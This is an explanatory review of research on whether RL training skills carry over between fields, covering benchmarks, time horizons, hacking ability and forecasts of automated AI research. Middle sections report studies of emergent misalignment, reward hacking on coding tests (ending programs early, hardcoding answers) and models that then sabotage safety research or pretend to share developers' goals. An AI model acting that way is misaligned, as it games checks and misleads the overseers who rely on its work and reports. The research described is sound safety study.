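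Training on harder problems made transfer worse in some cases. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a broad set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the smaller model's score on a competition benchmark rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on a set of fairly easy programming tasks fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

Models trained on the full mixture did about as well in each domain as models trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. A developer who wants a model with many skills can therefore add tasks from each field instead of relying on transfer, if the tasks can be scored. For science questions with open-ended answers, Cheng and colleagues had a small language model compare each answer with a reference answer. That approach is harder to apply to a legal brief, because two good briefs may make different arguments.

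### Agents trained on software tasks

Repairing software is closer to AI research than answering mathematics questions is. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the largest experiment in training an agent to do it. Xiaomi trained the model with RL in about 120,000 coding environments, and it improved at coding, other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Xiaomi still trained separate specialist models for mathematics, search and other tool use, and then trained the final model to learn from all of them, so it evidently did not expect coding practice to be enough.

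*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by another Chinese developer, found less transfer. A version of the model trained with RL only on code and search did not improve on three benchmarks that test the use of unfamiliar tools. RL on 4,417 artificial tasks from other areas, such as planning a three-day trip under complicated budget rules, did improve these scores. Both companies trained large models on tens of thousands of software tasks, so neither small models nor short training can easily explain the disagreement, and the choice of tests may matter more.

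Smaller experiments found modest effects. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training stage with about 4,000 coding-agent tasks improved coding but left mathematics and instruction-following almost unchanged. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) fine-tuned a model on records of agents working on software projects and tested it on closely related command-line tasks.

Two experiments at Surge AI, a company that builds training tasks, found larger gains. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 software and command-line tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried, four of which came out after they had collected the training tasks. But all six test coding or command-line work. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software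 Engineering*, studied transfer between less similar domains. They trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks, such as scheduling and working with spreadsheets, and tested it on software repair.

| Experiment | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | Coding and command line | Complete software systems | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Coding and command line | Software repair | 60.1% | 64.8% |
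| *Terminal-Universe* | Software projects | Command line | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| *Rufus-Air* | Coding and command line | Competition mathematics | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Ritchie and colleagues | Office work | Software repair | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The first row looks the most impressive, but it rests on only 20 tasks. The model solved one of them before training and five afterwards. The last row is better evidence of transfer between fields, because the office tasks contained no software engineering and the test had 731 tasks. It doesn't show that skill at software would improve office work.

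Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, investigated which training environments transfer best. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters in one of four simulations (an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, household chores or a science laboratory) and tested it in the other three. In preliminary runs, scores in the training environment rose while scores in the others fell. Surface similarity between environments predicted transfer poorly. Training on the puzzle prepared the model for the laboratory better than training on household chores did, even though the chores and the laboratory involve similar actions, such as picking up and moving objects.

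Skills carried over better from training environments that gave the agent more information to sort through and required longer plans. To test the effect of information, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training, and its performance in other environments improved. If the same holds for larger models, training on software engineering should transfer well, since a large project has many files that are irrelevant to a given change, and the change can take many steps.

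### Why skills might carry over

Skills may carry over between fields because the fields share reasoning steps. Writing a mathematical proof and writing a computer program both require dividing a problem into parts, keeping track of intermediate results and noticing contradictions. The gains in coding after RL on mathematics fit this explanation, as does the effect of RL on words like "but" and "so". Most training did not help with simulation, which fits this explanation less well because predicting a program's output also requires keeping track of intermediate results.

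Another explanation is that models learn work habits. After training on office tasks, the model that Ritchie and colleagues studied ran a formal test in 73% of its software repairs, up from 38%. It spent less effort looking up information it had already seen, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. The office tasks had not taught it to run software tests, but many had rewarded it for getting every detail of a long job right.

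The scoring rule in Mehta and colleagues shows how RL can encourage such habits. For changes to existing software, the reward was:

reward = share of requested checks passed, or 0 if any existing feature breaks

An agent that passes 3 of 12 checks scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks an old feature scores 0. The agent can't see the checks for the requested changes, so it does better if it tests its own work thoroughly. After training, the model tested its work this way in situations unlike any in its training. One benchmark task required a program to decompress files but included no tool for making compressed ones. The model first wrote a compressor so it could check whether its decompressor recovered the original files.

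The evidence for habits has weaknesses. Both teams looked mainly at tasks the model newly solved, so they cannot tell how common the habits are. Before RL, Ritchie and colleagues had their model imitate 3,000 successful runs on office tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6, so it may have copied good habits from Kimi instead of developing them through RL. They acknowledge that they did only one training run and did not compare it with the same amount of software training. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that its kind of training task is valuable.

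A third possibility is that RL teaches little that is new and instead makes a model use its existing skills more reliably. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If reinforcement learning (RL) raises its success rate to 50%, the model becomes far more useful on a single attempt, but it has not learned to solve a problem it could not solve before. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. With a few attempts, the model did better than it had before RL, but the advantage disappeared at 64 attempts. But on logic puzzles, the trained model solved problems that the original could not solve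 even with many attempts. A 32-billion-parameter model kept its advantage on both kinds of task, so RL may teach larger models more.

If transfer comes mainly from habits or existing skills, it should be strongest in fields that pretraining covered well. Before Mehta and colleagues trained their model, half of its failed attempts on one software benchmark passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature. More careful work can turn such near misses into successes, but it would help much less with a medical question if the model lacked the relevant facts.

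### Small models and nearby tests

Most of these experiments are far smaller than the training of a frontier model. Liu and colleagues trained for 150 steps, and Cheng and colleagues used 3,000 examples per domain. DeepSeek, by comparison, spent more than 10% as much on RL as on pretraining. Small experiments could overstate or understate transfer. Xiaomi's results suggest that transfer grows with more training, but *Breaking Barriers* found that longer training hurt performance in other fields.

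Many studies also test models on tasks close to those in training. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that researchers mostly evaluate agents on familiar kinds of tasks and interfaces. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) observes that most open research trains models on a single domain, typically code or mathematics, and reports gains in that domain. Even tests further from the training tasks usually have answers that a program can check, so they provide little evidence about whether training on code would improve a model's judgement on a question with no agreed answer. Correlations between benchmark scores cover more fields and more capable models, but they cannot establish cause as training experiments can.

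### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

Training can also transfer unwanted tendencies. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that had undisclosed security flaws. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, including by expressing a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour caused by training on a narrow task.

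The effect depended on what the training data implied about the model's intentions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not produce the effect. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), it largely disappeared when the same flawed code appeared as material for a security course. Learning to give insecure code to someone who had not asked for it seems to have made the model misbehave, since learning to write such code was not enough on its own.

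The size of the original effect is uncertain. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the misbehaviour rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked to show interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of the security flaws from that of fine-tuning in general.

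Only two of the 12 models misbehaved consistently across repeated runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Given a prompt about being betrayed by someone trusted, the version of one of these models trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun. If larger models are more prone to this kind of transfer, experiments on small models could miss it.

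Less intensive training weakened the effect. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of the seven runs with misbehaviour, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped early and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the coding task, with no statistically significant difference in misbehaviour from the secure-code copy. A small effect could still remain. For GPT-4o, much smaller adjustments at each training step removed about three quarters of the misbehaviour with almost no loss of performance on the coding task.

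*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers an explanation similar to the idea that RL brings out existing skills. It identified a pattern of internal activity that was associated with a misbehaving persona and was present in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model caused misbehaviour without any fine-tuning. The training apparently strengthened a character the model could already imitate, which would explain why a few thousand examples about code can affect so many other subjects.

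### Cheating on coding tasks

Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring, is harder for developers to avoid than training on deliberately insecure code. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a trace amount of cheating in the example answers made some models much more likely to cheat during later RL. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that models that had learned to cheat in some coding environments also cheated on new coding tasks, and that earlier training meant to give them a good character did not prevent this.

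In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that learning to cheat in coding environments could affect models' behaviour well beyond code. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, pretend to share their developers' goals and reason about harmful goals of their own.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the basic effect in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 103 programming problems with tests altered so that a correct program would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers, and its instructions hinted at these tricks. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end of training. The model also misbehaved more in situations unrelated to programming. In one, it was a trading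 assistant that could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

Models that trained on a version of the environment without the loopholes did not show this increase. Neither did models that cheated just as much but were told during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. Like the security course, these instructions gave the model an innocent reason for the behaviour. This method, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable of the remedies that Anthropic tested. However, Jose and Stastny note that it had no measurable benefit in another replication with different models.

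They also tried giving the model the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to describe reward hacking more favourably and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored higher on misbehaviour (0.37 to 0.55 across runs) than models that had never seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36). A model's stated beliefs can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will affect it.

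Inoculation prompting limits how far the misbehaviour spreads but does not stop the cheating, so a developer that wants working code still has to find and fix the flaws in its tests.

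## Comparing abilities across domains, and what transfer implies

Comparisons of finished models cover more fields than training experiments do. If skills carry over easily, a model that is good in one field should be good in most others, and no field should lag far behind the rest.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

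Factor analysis reduces many correlated scores to a few underlying factors. It goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and attributed this to a single general intelligence. Principal component analysis, a closely related method, starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

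share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With five unrelated benchmarks the share is 20%. It rises to 60% if r is 0.5 and to 90% if r is 0.875.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it is much like an average of all the benchmarks. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poor at visual tests and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

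Other studies found an even larger general factor. It explained almost 70% of the variation in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models. For people, the usual figure is 40–60%. These percentages depend heavily on which tests a study includes. For example, ten written exams will produce a large general factor more easily than a set that also includes driving and cooking. *ADELE technical blog* points out that one analysis of language models found three factors while another found only one, and argues that such analyses need tests that cover most of the relevant abilities.

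### Why scores can rise together without transfer

Suppose a company has separate teams for code, law and chemistry. No skill carries over between the fields, but each team raises its own benchmark score by ten points a year. Three successive models then score 40, 50 and 60 on all three benchmarks. The benchmark scores are perfectly correlated and a single factor explains all the variation, even though there is no transfer.

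Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so improving that ability improves the model at every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers work on each one because customers want models that can do many things.

Developers do train models on many domains. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reports in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that it trained the model with RL across "hundreds of downstream domains" at once and saw consistent gains in every domain. Such gains could occur whether transfer between domains is strong or absent.

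Comparing models of different ages makes the problem worse, because newer models are better at almost everything. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) therefore splits models by release date. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The drop could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. With so few models, the first component must also explain at least a third of the variation, whatever the scores are.

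The variation that the general factor leaves unexplained is more informative about transfer. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI regards this as weak evidence for the contingent world. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark fitted the data better than a general factor alone or six unrelated factors. They also found that progress on one benchmark can come with worse performance on another. Many of these models are variants of the same few originals, though, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

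Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, also had uneven abilities. It scored close to leading US models on popular benchmarks in July 2026, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it was far behind them in hacking and mathematics. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot may have worked hardest on the skills that popular benchmarks measure. Or K3 may have been somewhat weaker in general, and the popular benchmarks may have been too easy to show it.

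Epoch AI proposes a better test, which is to measure an unusual skill that no company has trained for and check whether the scores still follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contain.

### Time horizons in other domains

Time horizons, unlike correlations, can show how far AI ability in one field lags behind ability in another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated them from nine existing benchmarks. For benchmarks with only an overall published score, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own software tasks, then calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

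| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and competition mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful estimate | – |

METR gives no horizon for video because longer videos were barely harder for models than shorter ones. The other estimates are noisy, and some extend beyond the longest tasks in the benchmark.

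The difference in levels is evidence against very strong transfer. Models that could do software tasks lasting more than an hour often failed at computer tasks that take people a minute or two. Some of these failures had a narrow cause. Inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

When progress is exponential, a fiftyfold gap can also mean a fairly short lag. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows fiftyfold in less than two years, and METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind. At the slower rate of improvement in self-driving, the same growth would take more than nine years.

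In 2025 METR did not know whether domains with short horizons would catch up. Computer use has since improved a great deal. When *Where's my ten minute AGI?* appeared, the best AI systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, compared with about 73% for people. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* listed scores of 79% to 85% for leading models on a revised version of the benchmark. A lagging skill can therefore catch up quickly, but the reason is unclear. Better general reasoning or a lot of practice at using computers may have helped.

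AI systems have improved at hacking about as fast as at software engineering. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon for hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The equivalent figure for METR's software tasks was 4.2 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the hacking trend predicted. Hacking horizons may still be shorter than software ones. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon for hacking at roughly three hours. METR's estimate for the same model on software was about 12 hours, but the two used different tasks, so the comparison is only approximate.

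### Where models lag, and where nobody has measured

Physical work is the clearest weakness of AI systems. METR (2026) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Visual tasks have also been difficult. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some tests are so easy for people and so hard for models that they don't fit on a single scale of difficulty.

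Many other fields have no comparable measurements. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either. In biology, *BixBench3* (2026) explains that most earlier benchmarks consist of questions or isolated analyses, whereas one software benchmark has projects that would take experts 40 to 400 hours. A lack of long tests may partly explain why biology has no long measured horizon.

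Models' ability is hardest to assess on work whose results can't be checked. Tasks that a program can grade are also easy to train on, so models are probably weaker in unmeasured fields than benchmarks suggest.

### Two cases of hacking skill

Two companies have disclosed something about how their models learned to hack, which makes hacking a useful test of transfer.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had been good at finding security flaws but bad at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. Anthropic gave both models flaws in the Firefox browser to exploit. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and got partway on 29 more. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic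 did not explicitly train the model for these skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

If so, this is an impressive case of transfer. But Anthropic did not publish the training data or compare Mythos with a version trained without security material. A model can also practise hacking without anyone intending it, because ordinary software work includes finding and fixing security flaws. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) goes further and raises the suspicion that Mythos was the first model with serious RL training in hacking. This contradicts Anthropic's account but is technically plausible, since Carlini and colleagues note that a program can reliably confirm many of the flaws in question, which would make them good material for RL.

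While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at hacking. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security tasks in reinforcement learning (RL) and to security content in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, although including security tasks in RL comes close to doing so. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

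It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to take control of it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives the older model's score.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
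| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |

The released model kept 83% of the improvement over K3 (47.7 of 57.2 percentage points), so most of the improvement did not depend on the removed material. The effect of the removal looks larger when measured by unsolved tasks, whose share doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

This is better evidence of transfer than Anthropic's statement, but it does not prove that general coding practice alone taught the model to hack. Both versions of K3.1 Pro were built on K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks and so must have already learned something about security. Moonshot's filter may also have missed relevant material, such as routine bug fixes in ordinary projects. Moonshot wrote the test itself, and nobody outside the company has seen the version trained on the full data.

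Both cases also concern closely related skills. Writing an exploit requires reading code carefully, forming a theory about how it fails and running it to check, all of which a good programmer does when debugging. Neither case provides much evidence about whether better coding would make a model better at diagnosing patients. For safety, though, the Kimi result implies that removing the obvious training material for a dangerous skill may not remove much of the skill.

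### Direct and indirect routes

Automated AI research could make AI more capable in other fields directly, if skill in AI research carries over to them, or indirectly, if an AI system builds the data, environments and scoring methods used to train its successor. Nearly all the evidence on transfer concerns the direct route. The indirect route could work even in Epoch AI's contingent world, where developers have to invest separately in every gain in every field. Much of that investment is the labour of preparing data and tasks, which automated researchers would make much cheaper, so weak transfer does not imply that AI will remain narrow.

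The indirect route still needs feedback from the field itself, and that can be slow. Suppose preparing a model for a new field takes 20 weeks of research labour plus some time waiting for results from the field. Automated researchers do the labour ten times as fast but can't shorten the wait:

| Time spent waiting | Total before | Total after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 22 weeks | 4 weeks | 5.5 times |
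| 20 weeks | 40 weeks | 22 weeks | 1.8 times |
| 100 weeks | 120 weeks | 102 weeks | 1.2 times |

A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) named biology, chemistry and drug discovery as fields where confirming a result can take months or years of laboratory work. Better AI could reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing them well, and a company with enough laboratories could run many at once, but neither would shorten the time cells take to grow.

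### Strong, partial and weak transfer

How soon faster AI research would affect other domains depends on how strongly capabilities transfer and how quickly feedback arrives. Nobody has measured these delays, so the table gives only what seems likely in each case.

| Transfer | Biology | Persuasion | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: skill in AI research carries over to most intellectual work | Expert analysis almost at once, laboratory results months or years later | Almost at once | Better control software at once, reliable machines only after building and testing |
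| Partial: it carries over to related fields, and others need their own training | Computational work soon, laboratory judgement after training on experimental data | Perhaps within months | Years later, unless simulations become much better |
| Weak: every field needs its own training | Only where developers obtain enough data and a way to score results | After dedicated training | Little change until robots have collected far more data |

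The evidence fits partial transfer best. Coding, mathematics and hacking have improved at similar rates, and Kimi K3.1 Pro improved greatly at hacking even without most of the training material dedicated to it. Yet computer use was about two years behind software engineering in 2025, and self-driving has improved much more slowly than either. In the training experiments, some related skills also improved clearly, while others improved little or not at all.

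AI systems that become good at AI research could become good at persuasion sooner than at biology or robotics, even if transfer is only partial. Persuasion relies mainly on language, which pretraining covers well. A developer can measure it within minutes by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation, and can do this with thousands of people at once, though it would take longer to learn whether the change of opinion lasts. A robot has to collect its experience in real time and can break things in the process. Simulations are faster, but a robot trained in one may fail when real objects behave differently.

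Even strong transfer would not settle how quickly the physical world changes. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) asks how many years of progress in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft would fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists. On the "fast takeoff" view, AI systems first improve themselves for some months and then, within months or even days, develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the "slow takeoff" view, this self-improvement speeds up only once machines also automate the physical side of AI production, so the same transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks of AI expect no takeoff at all and think automated science would be at most modestly faster than today's.

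On the slow-takeoff view, physical technology would visibly improve before AI could fully replace scientists, but on the fast-takeoff view it would hardly improve while AI systems were improving themselves. A lack of progress in robotics or medicine would then be poor evidence that nothing important was happening in AI research.

Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho object that predictions of this kind often rest only on how capable AI will become. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), they argue that forecasters rarely analyse how hard the technologies would be to build, and should work through the engineering with explicit assumptions about what AI can do. This objection applies most to the fast view, because it allows the least time for building and testing.

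Institutions also add delays. A new drug needs clinical trials and a regulator's approval however quickly an AI system designed it, and a hospital may take years to change its procedures. Persuasion faces fewer such obstacles, because AI companies already have products that very large numbers of people talk to.

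## Forecasts and expert judgement

Slow clinical trials and slow robots will limit the effects of automated AI research only once AI systems can do that research. Informed people have estimated when that will be, and many of their estimates have changed sharply since 2024.

### Eight interviews and a large survey

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, reports Epoch AI's interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. The participants described their daily work, predicted how far AI would automate it within five years, and commented on draft tests for AI agents. Two expected that by 2029 agents would turn plain-language descriptions into working code and finished experiments, which could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected modest help from better coding assistants. One participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

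All eight expected automation to centre on coding, and they named reliability, open-ended planning, long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty as obstacles to automating the rest. Two years later, the two optimists seem to have been the most accurate about engineering, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. The prediction all eight shared has also held up fairly well, because people still set the research priorities.

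Owen also cites a survey in which more than half of AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI could do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044. Individual answers ranged from years to centuries, and other wordings of the question produced different results.

### What divided the Georgetown workshop

Participants in the July 2025 workshop agreed that companies already use their best models to build better ones, and that an intelligence explosion is possible and justifies preparing now. Some expected automation to lead rapidly to AI far more capable than people in every domain, while others expected slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short of people in some key areas.

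Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind:

- Explosion: AI does a growing share of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and a 20% boost to productivity becomes tenfold and eventually a thousandfold.
- Fizzle: AI does a growing share, but the research yields too little to keep the gains compounding.
- Amdahl's law: AI takes over some activities, such as coding, and the activities it can't do set the pace.
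- Expanding pie: Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution, so people remain central even if research moves fast.

New data may not settle which model of AI progress is right, because each camp can explain away evidence against its view. In 2025 AI systems were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected a plateau could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that AI systems would soon catch up. AI systems have since caught up on computer-use benchmarks, which favours the second camp, though it is unclear why they improved.

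The same problem affects the growing share of research that AI does. If companies have automated the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, they may only reach the hard ones sooner because of their fast progress so far.

Participants also disagreed about transfer across domains. Some found it self-evident that an AI system able to automate AI research would succeed at many other things, while others expected each new field to need costly data collection. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task, as AI research becomes more automated. Rising sample efficiency would support the first view.

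### A pilot forecast of threefold acceleration

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to quantify these disagreements by surveying eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in general forecasting contests. The main question was how likely it was that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to match that in two.

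| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concludes that seeing how AI does on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. But almost all of the change is in the superforecasters' answers, and it is odd that such strong evidence left the experts' median nearly unchanged. With eight people, a median can stay the same even when individual answers change a lot. Neither group thought that AI beating people on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench would be very informative, since many already expected it by 2027.

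The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for all four, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), while superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention.

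Any two-year period that qualifies must begin by the end of 2026, so the outcome depends largely on 2027 and 2028. METR later found a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, but this doesn't settle the outcome because the finding covers only one company over about one year and is based on benchmark scores instead of effective compute.

### Extrapolating time horizons, then uplift

The AI Futures Project publishes its model and revises its forecasts several times a year. It first dated the automated coder by extrapolating METR's time horizon. With a constant doubling time, the calculation is:

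months to go = doubling time × log₂(horizon needed / current horizon)

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the time horizon needed, at 80% success, from three years of work to one, and his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's one-hour horizon and counting a year as 2,000 working hours, the new estimates give 11 doublings and a date around the end of 2029, compared with early 2032 under the old ones. Kokotajlo's median was earlier, in mid-2028. Forecasters disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up, and nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any would.

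In August the team therefore added a method based on coding uplift, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe as their favourite. It assumes that the gain from AI, or uplift minus one, grows exponentially:

uplift after t months = 1 + (current uplift − 1) × 2^(t / doubling time)

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. On these estimates, the gain (uplift minus 1) has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift would reach 20 in May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with the inputs. An uplift of 1.2 is the upper end of the range from METR's follow-up experiment, and 4 is what Anthropic's staff reported.

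| Current uplift | Gain doubles every 3.6 months | Gain doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | August 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | June 2027 | September 2027 |

The doubling time is the weaker input. It relies on two Anthropic surveys in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months, but the first survey included only people selected because they used Claude Code heavily. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of 5 months partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the surveys implied too fast a trend.

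A third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

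### A forecast that moved out and back

The team's best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a detailed scenario of how AI might automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely year, but it was not their median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion as 2028 and recommends reading the 2027 story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile.

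| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | In 2027 |

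The medians hide a lot of uncertainty. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The team also grades its scenario against events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the estimate was 70–90%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a version of SWE-bench in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted 85%. In the scenario, China's government also consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened.

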